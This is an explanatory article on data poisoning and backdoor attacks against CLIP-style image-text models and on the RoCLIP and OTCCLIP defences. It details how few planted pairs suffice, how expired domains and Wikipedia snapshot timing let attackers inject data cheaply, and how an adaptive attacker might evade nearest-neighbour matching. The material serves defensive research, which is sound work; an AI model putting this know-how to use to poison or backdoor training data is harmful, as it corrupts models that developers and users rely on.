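# Training CLIP-style models safely on poisoned web data

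## How CLIP learns from web data and how poisoned pairs corrupt it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that turns images and sentences into vectors in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the sentence "a photo of a dog". OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The captions were whatever text websites carried beside the images, so nobody had to label them by hand. This made the data cheap and freed the model from a fixed list of objects. By contrast, ImageNet, the standard hand-labelled collection of photographs, cost an estimated several million dollars to label and covers 1,000 kinds of object, according to *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021).

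Web data is also easy to tamper with. Data poisoning means planting examples in a training set so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. CLIP-style models are unusually vulnerable because a few planted image-caption pairs among millions can change how the model classifies a chosen image. Several proposed defences either break the false pairing between image and caption or avoid training on it. Almost all published tests of these defences use datasets of 80,000 to 3 million pairs, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train CLIP.

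### The two encoders and the CLIP loss

A CLIP model has an image encoder, a neural network that converts a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which converts a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. These vectors are called embeddings. The model scales each embedding to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated.

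Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a caption, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. As the review chapter in *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes it, training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of all the others. The objective that does this is the CLIP loss, a form of the contrastive loss known as InfoNCE. In the notation of Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, it reads:

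$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_j^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle z_k^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle z_j^I, z_k^T\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $z_j^I$ is the embedding of the j-th image, $z_j^T$ is the embedding of its caption, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The temperature τ is a learned parameter that sets how much differences in similarity count.

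A batch might contain three pairs: a cat with "a cat asleep on a sofa", an aeroplane with "a jet on the runway", and a basketball with "a kid playing with a basketball". This gives nine similarities, three of them for real pairs. If the cat photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the other two, and τ is 0.1, the numerator for the cat is exp(3), about 20.1. The denominator adds two terms of exp(1), about 2.7 each, to give 25.5. The fraction is 0.79, which can be read as the probability that the model picks the cat's own caption from the three. Its negative logarithm, 0.24, is the cat's contribution to the first sum. The aeroplane and the basketball contribute in the same way. The second sum does the same for each caption, using the probability that the model picks the right image. Dividing by 2N, here six, averages the six terms.

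Training lowers this loss by adjusting both encoders so that each image moves towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. Nothing in the formula tests whether a caption is true. Suppose an attacker has planted the cat photograph with the caption "a jet on the runway", and that early in training its similarity to each of the three captions in its batch is 0.1. The fraction is one third and the loss term is 1.10, more than four times the term for the correct cat pair. The pull on a pair's similarity is proportional to one minus the fraction, which is 0.67 for the false pair and 0.21 for the correct one, so on that step the pull is about three times as strong for the false pair.

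Over a whole training run, clean pairs have an advantage that this small example leaves out. Yang and colleagues argue that thousands of cat photographs with cat captions push the encoders in the same direction, while a poisoned pair pushes against the pairs around it, mostly alone. The experiments below measure how few poisoned pairs an attacker needs to overcome that resistance.

### Zero-shot classification and the linear probe

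A trained CLIP model outputs similarities rather than labels. Researchers usually derive classifications from these in two ways and report both. In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, the user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {label}", embeds the resulting sentences, and assigns an image to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to it. OpenAI published 80 such templates with CLIP, so attackers can read them too.

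A linear probe does not use the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, embeds labelled images, and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. The probe's accuracy depends only on how well the image embeddings separate the classes, whereas zero-shot accuracy depends on how well images and texts line up. An attack that corrupts the image encoder can reduce either accuracy, but does not always reduce both.

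### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Targeted poisoning aims at one particular image. The attacker picks an image x′, picks a wrong label for it, say "basketball", and collects a set of captions about basketballs. The planted pairs are then

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x', c) : c \in \text{caption set}\}$$

that is, the same image over and over with a different basketball caption each time. The rest of the model's behaviour stays normal, which makes the attack hard to notice from overall accuracy.

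In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, a mark of their choosing, to many different images $x_i$ and pairs the resulting images $x_i \oplus bd$ with captions for the target class. When the attack works, the model assigns the target class to any test image with the trigger.

Captions for either attack are easy to find. Carlini and Terzis searched the training data for captions that contained the target word. Some were poor, such as one that described a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but enough were good for the attack to work. Their alternative was to use CLIP's 80 templates. Automatic cleaning often removes duplicate images from such datasets, but an attacker can evade it by adding a little random noise to each copy or changing a few words in the caption.

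Using varied captions also matters because training can lower the loss on a false pair by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the image's, or both. Only moving the image's embedding helps an attacker who wants that image misclassified. If the attacker uses one caption, the text encoder might absorb the whole change. With dozens of different captions, it is easier for the model to move the one image embedding than all the caption embeddings. Carlini and Terzis point out that CLIP is harder to attack than an ordinary classifier in one respect, because the attacker controls only the embedding and has to hope that the classifier built on top of it classifies it as intended.

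Four image backdoors recur in tests of defences. The table gives the poison rates (planted pairs as a share of all training pairs) used in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024), which introduced the SafeCLIP defence. It also gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class, for an undefended CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a dataset of about 3 million captioned web images.

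| Backdoor | What the attacker does | Poison rate | Success on undefended CLIP, CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Puts a small visible patch on the image | 0.05% | 100% |
| Blended | Mixes a faint noise pattern into the whole image | 0.15% | 100% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly, with no added pattern | 0.15% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | Puts the trigger on images that already show the target class, so the captions stay true | 0.15% | 58.3% |

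Blended, WaNet and label-consistent attacks needed a higher poisoning rate because they failed to poison the model at lower ones. These backdoors follow the method in *CleanCLIP* (2023), which added the trigger to 1,500 random images from CC3M and replaced each caption with one for the target class. The label-consistent attack instead keeps the true captions. It is also the weakest of the four in the table, probably because a true caption makes the model less likely to attend to the trigger.

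### How few pairs it takes

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study these attacks on models that learn from image-caption pairs. They trained CLIP models from scratch for 30 epochs (full passes through the data) on either CC3M or a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The models used a ResNet-50 image encoder and a transformer text encoder. For targeted poisoning, they chose a random image from the CC3M validation set and a random ImageNet class as the wrong label, then planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs.

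Planting three pairs in CC3M, or 0.0001% of the data, made the model give one target image the attacker's label 40% of the time in zero-shot classification with 1,000 possible classes. Planting 15 pairs in the 15 million of YFCC, the same share, worked 20% of the time. Each rate comes from 32 trained models, so 40% is about 13 successes and could easily have been ten points higher or lower. Poisoning 0.0001% of the data gives the attacker somewhat worse than even odds on one image at almost no cost, though later papers often cite the result as proof that this share is "enough". The planted pairs did not significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary test images in any of the models, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

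The backdoor attack needed more poisoned pairs. Its trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch in the corner of a 224 × 224 image, covering less than 1% of the area. A poison rate of 0.01% (300 pairs in CC3M) gave a 50% success rate against zero-shot classifiers. At that rate, the encoder had in effect learned the patch as a kind of object. Two images with the patch had an embedding similarity of 0.78, whatever else they showed, compared with about 0.1 for two random clean images.

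Because measuring each success rate required training dozens of models (the backdoor runs alone took about 10,000 GPU-hours), Carlini and Terzis used this clustering as a less compute-intensive measure for the rest of their experiments. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels had no effect, 4 × 4 was enough for the attack to begin working, and patches beyond 16 × 16 brought no clear gain. With fewer than 300 planted pairs, the attack worked better when the patch stayed in one corner, but above that number random placement worked far better. Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million learned it erratically, and one with 30 million learned it every time. This is a reason to doubt that scale will dilute the problem, though the largest model in that comparison is small by today's standards. A later section covers how the number of planted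 pairs trades off against the size of the dataset.

Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could make the zero-shot classifier fail while a linear probe on the same image encoder behaved properly. Under targeted poisoning, by contrast, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. They offered no explanation for the difference, but a linear probe that behaves properly does not rule out a backdoor.

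Ordinary supervised training, where each image comes with a label from a fixed list, seems to need far more poison. Carlini and Terzis put the average for earlier attacks at 1% of the training data, and 0.1% for a targeted attack on semi-supervised learning, which mixes labelled with unlabelled images. Against 0.0001%, the first figure is four orders of magnitude higher. Three things explain the gap:

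- The 1% figure comes from clean-label attacks. A human reviews the labels of a curated dataset, so the attacker has to leave them correct and can only influence the model indirectly, through subtle changes to many images. CLIP's training data gets no such review, and the attacker can write the false association straight into the caption.
- Contrastive models overfit more. The gap between their performance on training data and on new data is larger than for supervised classifiers, so a few odd pairs leave a stronger mark.
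- Speed differs. According to Yang and colleagues in the SafeCLIP paper, a supervised model has to train on poisoned data for several epochs before an attack succeeds, whereas for CLIP a single pass over the poisoned pairs can do it.

The clean-label point matters most. Part of the gap comes from comparing an unrestricted attack on CLIP with a clean-label attack on supervised models, so a supervised dataset scraped from the web without review would be more exposed than the 1% suggests. This does not make CLIP any safer, though, because its training data is collected without review.

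### How planted pairs reach a web dataset

An attacker still has to get the poisoned pairs into the data that somebody downloads. Most poisoning research assumes the attacker can do this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found that it costs very little.

The way these datasets are distributed makes them vulnerable to poisoning. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million pairs. It is too large and too legally awkward to distribute as image files, so its maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions instead. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can serve any image at its old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainers and later downloaders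 see different images at the same address.

Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.04% of those in CC3M were hosted on expired domains. Many of these domains were for sale. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% of LAION-400M for $1,000. Even COYO-700M, a new dataset, had 0.1% of its images on cheap expired domains on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year. To see whether people still downloaded the datasets from the original addresses, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and returned an error page to every one. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

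An attacker who buys a domain controls the image but not the caption, which stays fixed in the index. The attacker can therefore choose addresses whose captions already mention the desired class and replace the images. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, across ten ImageNet classes. The resulting CLIP model gave the target image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. When the goal was instead to make the content filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless image as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because the experiment used one model and a small number of targets, but it is a rare test at roughly the scale of OpenAI's own data.

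Attackers can also exploit the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Wikipedia publishes these on a fixed schedule and processes articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article minutes before its turn and have the edit preserved even if a moderator soon reverts it. By a conservative estimate, 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles were vulnerable to this. The attack matters more for language models than for CLIP, because the snapshots contain text, although some image datasets do index pictures from Wikipedia. An attacker can also simply post a mislabelled picture and wait for a crawler to collect it, which is free, but the picture may not end up in any dataset.

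This vulnerability has since been partly fixed. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began to publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if a single byte of the image changes. The most common download tool added an option to check them. However, keeping only images that match their hashes would discard most of CC3M. Of its 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched. The other 1.8 million had changed since 2018, presumably mostly because websites often resize and re-encode their images. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

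Security researchers and public bodies still consider web-hosted training data open to poisoning through expired domains. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, ICLR 2025) puts the cost of controlling 0.01% of CLIP's training data by buying expiring domains as low as $10. Allied government agencies named split-view poisoning as a threat in their joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025, according to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for filtering poisoned pairs, cites Carlini and colleagues as having established practical routes into web-hosted data. These sources endorse the earlier result more than they add new measurements. The detailed figures for expired domains date from 2022 and 2023, and the share of a given dataset that an attacker could buy today may be larger,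 since domains keep expiring, or smaller where downloaders check hashes.

There is no known poisoning attack on CLIP-style training, so concern about the threat is based on attacks being inexpensive and demonstrably feasible. Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found no malicious case, only a domain squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. Some people are willing to poison training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a project that urges website owners to feed corrupted material to AI crawlers, but the material is faulty computer code aimed at language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf et al., 2026) also deals with text for language models.

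### What the defences assume about the attacker

Papers on defending CLIP share a threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker. The attacker wants the model to misclassify certain images and classify all others correctly. The attacker can add a small share of the training pairs and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, but cannot alter the training run. Carlini and Terzis also assume that the attacker cannot influence what users later build on the model.

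The SafeCLIP paper, by Yang and colleagues, assumes an attacker can poison up to 0.05% of the dataset in targeted attacks and 0.15% in backdoor attacks. Their 2023 paper, which introduced the defence RoCLIP, allows up to 1%. The 0.05% figure is realistic at the prices above, since it corresponds to roughly 200,000 images in LAION-400M, about what $1,000 would have bought in expired domains. The defence papers also assume the attacker can write the captions, which a buyer of expired domains cannot do, so in that respect their tests are harsher than the cheapest known attack.

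The assumption that matters most in practice is that the attacker knows the training algorithm. An attacker who knows which defence the developer uses can design the poisoned pairs to get around it. If a defence's threat model includes this knowledge, testing the defence only against standard triggers doesn't show that it works under that threat model.

### The first epoch

A false pair starts out with low similarity between image and caption, but ordinary CLIP training raises that similarity very quickly. Training for a while and then discarding the lowest-scoring pairs therefore doesn't work well as a filter. When Yang and colleagues trained a standard CLIP model on data with a 0.01% poison rate, the similarity distributions for poisoned and clean pairs almost completely overlapped after one epoch.

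Repetition helps explain how a model can learn a backdoor so quickly. In a dataset the size of CC3M, 0.01% is 300 pairs. If all of them carry the same trigger, the model trains on that trigger 300 times in one epoch, each time with a caption from the same category.

A year earlier, Yang and the same two colleagues wrote in the RoCLIP paper that a model has to train on poisoned pairs consistently for the attack to work, and that the similarity of poisoned pairs grows more slowly than that of clean ones early in training. The SafeCLIP paper reports that training on them once can be enough. The two accounts can both be right if the lag exists only within the first epoch, or if it depends on how many pairs the attacker plants. The published plot covers only one poison rate. The later finding is the safer one to act on when planning a training run. It means that developers have to sort the pairs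 before applying the CLIP loss at full strength, and that a developer who discovers the poisoning after an epoch of normal training can no longer use the model's own similarity scores to find the poisoned pairs.

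## Replacing each image's caption with its nearest neighbour: RoCLIP and OTCCLIP

RoCLIP trains on poisoned data without trying to identify the poisoned pairs. Every few epochs, it trains each image on the most similar caption from a large queue of other captions, instead of the image's own. If an attacker has paired a deer photograph with a caption about a truck, the replacement should describe a deer, or at least some other animal. Yang and colleagues presented the method in 2023 as the first effective defence for training CLIP from scratch. OTCCLIP, introduced in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, EMNLP 2025), keeps this scheme but changes how it measures the similarity between an image and a caption.

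### Where poisoned pairs sit early in training

RoCLIP relies on an observation about the first epochs of training, when other pairs do little to reinforce a poisoned pair's effect and the clean pairs around it counteract it. Training on a deer image with a truck caption moves the image away from other deer images, but not all the way to the trucks, and moves the caption away from other truck captions. For a while, both the image and the caption lie outside the clusters that the attacker wants them to join.

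If the deer image is not yet close to truck captions in general, its nearest caption in a random collection is unlikely to be about a truck. Yang and colleagues checked this by training on data containing 15 poisoned deer images with truck captions and recording which captions the search returned. It matched most clean images with captions from their own category, and the deer images with captions from categories other than trucks.

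Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the embeddings that CLIP models learn from poisoned data, where backdoored samples have far sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. Their result covers only backdoors, but it suggests that poisoned images keep an unusual position in the embedding space.

The observation is more convincing for images than for captions. Attackers usually copy their captions from real pairs, and the text encoder gives identical captions identical embeddings. The planted pair pulls a copied truck caption towards the deer image, but the original pair pulls it back towards a truck image, so it can't move very far from the other truck captions. The defence therefore depends mostly on the image encoder still placing the deer image near other deer images.

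A simpler way to use the same lag is to drop the pairs with the lowest similarity. Yang and colleagues tried this on CC1M, a random sample of 1 million pairs from CC3M. They measured similarities at epoch 1, when the gap between poisoned and clean pairs was widest, and set the threshold knowing exactly which pairs were poisoned. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a threshold that removed 95% of the poisoned pairs also removed 87.7% of the clean ones. Many clean web captions also fit their images badly. Replacing captions doesn't require separating poisoned pairs from clean ones.

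### The algorithm

Before training, the developer fills a caption pool, a first-in-first-out queue of fixed size, with the embeddings of randomly chosen captions. For each batch of N pairs, training goes as follows.

1. Augment every image and caption, that is, alter them slightly at random.
2. In every K-th epoch, find the caption in the pool $\mathcal{P}$ that is nearest to each augmented image:

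$$z_{nn(j)}^{T}=\arg\min_{z_p^T\in\mathcal{P}}\lVert z_j^I-z_p^T\rVert_2$$

3. Compute the CLIP loss with this caption in place of the image's own, and update both encoders.
4. Add the embeddings of the batch's N original captions to the end of the queue and discard the oldest N.
5. In all other epochs, skip the search and apply the ordinary CLIP loss to the augmented original pairs.

All embeddings have length one, so the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and the nearest caption in step 2 is also the most similar one. The loss in step 3 is the CLIP loss with $z_{nn(k)}^{T}$ in place of every caption embedding $z_k^T$, so each image is pushed away from the captions found for the other images in the batch. When the pool is small, two images in a batch may have the same nearest caption. That caption then appears twice in the denominator, once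 as the right answer and once as a wrong one, so the fraction cannot exceed one half.

In the ordinary epochs (step 5), RoCLIP trains on all the original pairs with the full CLIP loss, including the poisoned ones. With K = 3, the standard setting, a run of 24 epochs has 8 matching epochs and 16 ordinary ones, so the model trains on the planted captions in two thirds of the run. Yang and colleagues believed that an attack needs consistent training on the poisoned pairs to succeed, so regular interruptions should be enough to stop it. They also considered the nearest-neighbour search unreliable, especially early in training, and wanted the ordinary epochs to keep the model accurate. Their later work on SafeCLIP found that one pass over poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack to succeed, which weakens their first reason for keeping the ordinary epochs.

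The published pseudocode also counts epochs from 1 and matches whenever K divides the epoch number, so with K = 3 the first two epochs are ordinary. Poisoned pairs can become inseparable from clean ones during those two epochs. A developer could easily start matching earlier, but the search would then run on encoders that have learned almost nothing. With K = 2 or K = 3, a 24-epoch run ends on a matching epoch, while a 25-epoch run ends on an ordinary one.

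Descriptions of when the queue is updated differ. In the text of the RoCLIP paper, the update happens after every batch, but in the pseudocode it happens only within matching epochs. In the SafeCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues describe an update at the end of every epoch. The difference affects how old the stored embeddings are. With a pool of 20,000 captions and batches of 512, updating after every batch replaces the whole queue about every 39 batches. If the queue is not updated during ordinary epochs, the first searches of a matching epoch compare images with captions that the text encoder embedded two epochs earlier. Anyone reproducing the method should check when the released code updates the queue.

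### A deer image planted with truck captions

Suppose an attacker has planted a photograph of a deer with the caption "a red truck on the highway", and the batch also contains images of a bowl of soup and a sailing boat. Let τ be 0.1. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

In a matching epoch, the search compares the deer image with every caption in the pool. The closest might be "a deer at the edge of a wood", with a similarity of 0.25, followed by "two horses in a field" at 0.19, while "a truck outside a warehouse" scores 0.08. The model then trains on the image paired with the deer caption. If the image's similarities to the captions found for the soup and the boat are 0.05 and 0, the numerator is exp(2.5), about 12.2, and the denominator is 12.2 + 1.6 + 1, about 14.8. The fraction is 0.82, so the pull towards the deer caption, which is proportional to one minus the fraction,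 is 0.18. The planted caption has no influence on the image in this step and is added to the end of the queue.

In an ordinary epoch, the model trains on the same image with the caption "a red truck on the highway". If the image and this caption have a similarity of 0.08, and the other two captions again have 0.05 and 0, the fraction is 2.2 divided by 4.9, or 0.46. The pull towards the truck caption is then 0.54, three times as strong as the pull towards the deer caption. With K = 3, there are two ordinary epochs for every matching one.

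A pair-by-pair count favours the attacker, but the rest of the data probably helps the defence. In both kinds of epoch, the clean animal photographs keep training the image encoder to place anything that looks like a deer near captions about deer. The planted copies counteract this training in ordinary epochs and reinforce it in matching epochs.

RoCLIP works only if the first matching epochs come before the image's nearest captions have changed, which is why K matters more than the other settings. Suppose two ordinary epochs raise the deer's similarity to truck captions from 0.08 to 0.30. The search in the third epoch then returns "a truck outside a warehouse", so the model trains the deer image on a truck caption in that epoch as well, and from then on matching helps the attacker.

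### Choosing K, the pool and the augmentations

Yang and colleagues used K = 3 by default and K = 2 against stronger attacks. With K = 2, half of all epochs are matching epochs. This stopped every targeted attack at the poison rate where 12.5% succeeded with K = 3, but it also lowers accuracy, especially in zero-shot classification. They stopped training at 24 epochs because accuracy had nearly levelled off and longer training made the model easier to poison.

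RoCLIP uses a pool the size of 2% of the dataset, or 20,000 captions for a million pairs. The pool has to be large enough to contain a caption similar to each clean image's own. It takes up negligible memory compared with the model.

The image augmentations are random cropping, horizontal flipping, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and blurring. The caption augmentations are synonym replacement, random word swaps and random word deletion. According to Yang and colleagues, these help most in the ordinary epochs, when nothing else weakens the planted pairs. A random crop can cut off a trigger in the corner of an image, and a deletion can remove the one word that names the attacker's class.

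To separate the contributions, they trained on 100,000 pairs from CC3M for 30 epochs, with 15 targeted poisoned pairs and 90 backdoored pairs. The last column gives linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

| Training method | Targeted attack success | Backdoor success | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 75% | 37.5% or 42.3% | 62.1% |
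| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both, pool of 256 captions (0.2%) | 0% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Both, pool of 2,048 captions (2%) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |
| Both, pool of 21,845 captions (20%) | 0% | 0% | 67.9% |

The two figures for backdoor success on plain CLIP come from different tables in the same paper.

Every pool size in this test blocked all the attacks, even a pool of 256 captions, the size of one batch. Larger pools only improved accuracy, and most of that gain came between pool sizes of 0.2% and 2%.

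Augmentation alone cut backdoor success from around 40% to 0.33%, leaving almost nothing for the pool to remove. Adding the pool lowered the success of the targeted attack from 12.5% to 0%, a difference of only two images if the ablation used 16 target images, as the main experiment did. Augmentation alone also gave the most accurate model in the table. The ablation therefore supports using both, but the evidence for the pool comes mainly from targeted poisoning.

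### RoCLIP's results against attacks

The main experiment used CC1M and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. For targeted poisoning, Yang and colleagues chose images and wrong labels the way Carlini and Terzis did, but attacked 16 images in one model and planted 50 captions for each, which is 0.005% of the data per target. This saved them from training dozens of models, but random variation in that single run could affect all 16 results. For the backdoor, they pasted a 16 × 16 patch of random colours into the top left corner of 150 images and tested the trained model on 300 ImageNet images with the same patch.

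Without a defence, the targeted attack succeeded for 93.75% of the targets (15 of 16). RoCLIP with K = 3 reduced this to 12.5% (2 of 16). Backdoor success fell from 78% to 0%. The reduction for targeted poisoning is too large to be chance, but a difference of one or two targets between settings could be. The backdoor result may be due more to augmentation than to matching, because the patch sat in a corner, where cropping is most likely to remove it, and no run at this scale used augmentation alone. Later papers that ran RoCLIP on the same dataset at higher poison rates found targeted success rates from 0% to 56.25%.

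Yang and colleagues also tested the other three backdoors on the 100,000-pair dataset, again with plain CLIP as the only baseline. Attack success fell from 28% to 0.33% for Blended (90 planted pairs), from 43.4% to 0.67% for WaNet (256 pairs) and from 97.3% to 0% for the label-consistent attack (512 pairs).

Matching is unlikely to explain the label-consistent result, because the captions in that attack are true. If an attacker puts a trigger on real truck photographs, the nearest caption for each one is another truck caption, so replacing the captions doesn't break the link between the trigger and trucks. Augmentation is a more plausible cause, since it alters or removes the trigger. Dropping the augmentations to save time or keep fine detail in the images may therefore weaken the defence against this attack.

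The hardest case for nearest-neighbour matching should be a wrong label that is nearly right. If an attacker wants a dog to pass for a cat, cat captions may be among the dog's nearest neighbours anyway. Yang and colleagues treated this as an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. They planted 15 poisoned pairs drawn from eight pairs of similar categories:

- cat and dog, shark and goldfish, snake and alligator, bee and butterfly, deer and buffalo;
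- soccer and basketball, hammer and screwdriver, train and minivan.

They report that RoCLIP remained effective. They also point out that an attacker who has to stay within similar categories has far fewer targets to choose from, which does make such an attack less useful. But the attacker in this test only chose similar categories. One who knows the algorithm could also adjust the image's pixels until its embedding lies near truck captions, so that the first search returns a truck caption. The test did not include that attack.

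### Matching patches to words: OTCCLIP

RoCLIP compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole caption. Zhang and colleagues argue that these vectors capture the dominant content but lose details, including some that would show a caption doesn't match its image. Their method, OTCCLIP, compares parts of the image with parts of the caption. The image encoder produces a vector for each region, or patch, before condensing them into one, and the text encoder produces a vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. OTCCLIP scores a caption by how closely its tokens can be matched to the image's patches.

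The mathematical tool is optimal transport, originally a way to plan shipments from several sources to several destinations at the lowest cost. Here each of the n patches holds 1/n of the total mass and each of the m tokens has to receive 1/m of it. Three objects define the problem:

- The cost matrix C contains, for each patch u and token v, the value $C_{uv} = 1 - S_{uv}$, where $S_{uv}$ is their similarity. Assigning a patch to a similar token is cheap.
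- The transport plan T contains the amount $T_{uv}$ that goes from patch u to token v. Its entries cannot be negative, its rows must sum to 1/n and its columns to 1/m.
- The total cost is $\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}C_{uv}$, and the optimal plan is the one that makes it smallest.

OTCCLIP uses one minus the lowest cost as the similarity between the image and the caption.

To see how this differs from comparing averages, suppose an image has two patches, one showing a deer and the other showing trees. Caption A has two tokens, "deer" and "forest", and caption B has "outdoor" and "scene". The deer patch has a similarity of 0.8 to "deer" and 0 to "forest". The tree patch has a similarity of 0 to "deer" and 0.6 to "forest". Both patches have a similarity of 0.4 to both tokens of caption B.

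If the encoders average their vectors, the similarity between image and caption is the mean of the four values, leaving aside the rescaling to length one. This gives 0.35 for caption A and 0.40 for caption B, so the vaguer caption wins. For optimal transport, the costs for caption A are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 1\\ 1 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

and each patch has a mass of 0.5 to send. The best plan sends all of the deer patch to "deer" and all of the tree patch to "forest", at a cost of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The score is 0.7. For caption B every entry of the cost matrix is 0.6, so every plan costs 0.6 and the score is 0.4. Optimal transport chooses caption A.

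Solving such problems exactly is slow, so OTCCLIP uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate plan by repeated rescaling. It adds a term that rewards spreading the mass out:

$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}-\varepsilon H(T),\qquad H(T)=-\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\log T_{uv}$$

(Zhang and colleagues write this term with a plus sign, which is correct only if H is the negative entropy.) The algorithm starts from a matrix with entries $\exp(-C_{uv}/\varepsilon)$. It rescales each row to the required sum, then each column, and repeats until both the row and column sums are right.

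For caption A with ε = 0.5, the starting matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.67 & 0.14\\ 0.14 & 0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

Rescaling the rows to sum to 0.5 gives 0.42 and 0.08 in the first row and 0.12 and 0.38 in the second. The columns now sum to 0.53 and 0.47, so the algorithm rescales them, which slightly changes the row sums. It repeats both steps until the values settle at 0.40 on the diagonal and 0.10 off it. This plan has a transport cost of 0.44, so the score is 0.56 instead of 0.7. With ε = 0.1 the result is almost exactly the optimal plan, but smaller values of ε generally need more iterations. OTCCLIP runs 100 iterations. It also solves one such problem for every image in the batch with every caption in the pool. For 256 images and 10,000 captions, that is 2.56 million problems per batch. Zhang and colleagues name this extra computation as the method's main limitation.

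The rest of the procedure follows RoCLIP. The caption with the highest score replaces the image's own, the pool is a first-in-first-out queue, and K is 2. In the pseudocode, the replacement happens only when K divides the epoch number, though the main text can give the impression that it happens in every epoch. If the pseudocode is right, OTCCLIP also trains on the planted captions in half of its epochs.

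OTCCLIP then trains the model with three losses. The first is the CLIP loss on the whole-image and whole-caption vectors, using the matched captions. The second, the inter-modality loss, is the transport cost between each image's patches and the tokens of its matched caption. Lowering it draws each patch towards the tokens that receive most of its mass, which Zhang and colleagues expect to limit the harm of a poor match. For example, if a caption about a deer in snow has replaced one about a deer in a forest, the transport plan links the deer patch mainly to "deer", so "snow" has less influence on it.

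This protection is limited because the transport plan requires every patch to send all its mass somewhere. A caption unrelated to the image therefore gets as much total mass as a perfect one, so in an ordinary epoch the inter-modality loss also draws the deer's patches towards the words of the planted truck caption. The loss contains only matched pairs, so only the CLIP loss can push wrong pairs apart.

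The third loss, the intra-modality loss, is the transport cost between an image's patches and those same patches, plus the equivalent for the caption's tokens. It is meant to preserve relations within each modality, such as the positions of several identical tyres on a car, which matching to the single word "tyre" would blur. A false pairing can't corrupt this loss because it never compares images with text. If the patch vectors have length one, the loss would be zero under exact transport, because each patch can send its mass to itself at zero transport cost. It affects training only because the Sinkhorn plan spreads some of the mass to similar patches. OTCCLIP applies it only every second epoch, with a weight of 0.4, against 1 for the CLIP loss and 2 for the inter-modality loss.

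In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues removed the components one at a time and measured targeted poisoning:

| Version of OTCCLIP | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP similarity in place of optimal transport for the matching | 12.5% |
| No inter-modality loss | 0% |
| No intra-modality loss | 0% |
| No CLIP loss on the matched captions | 25% |

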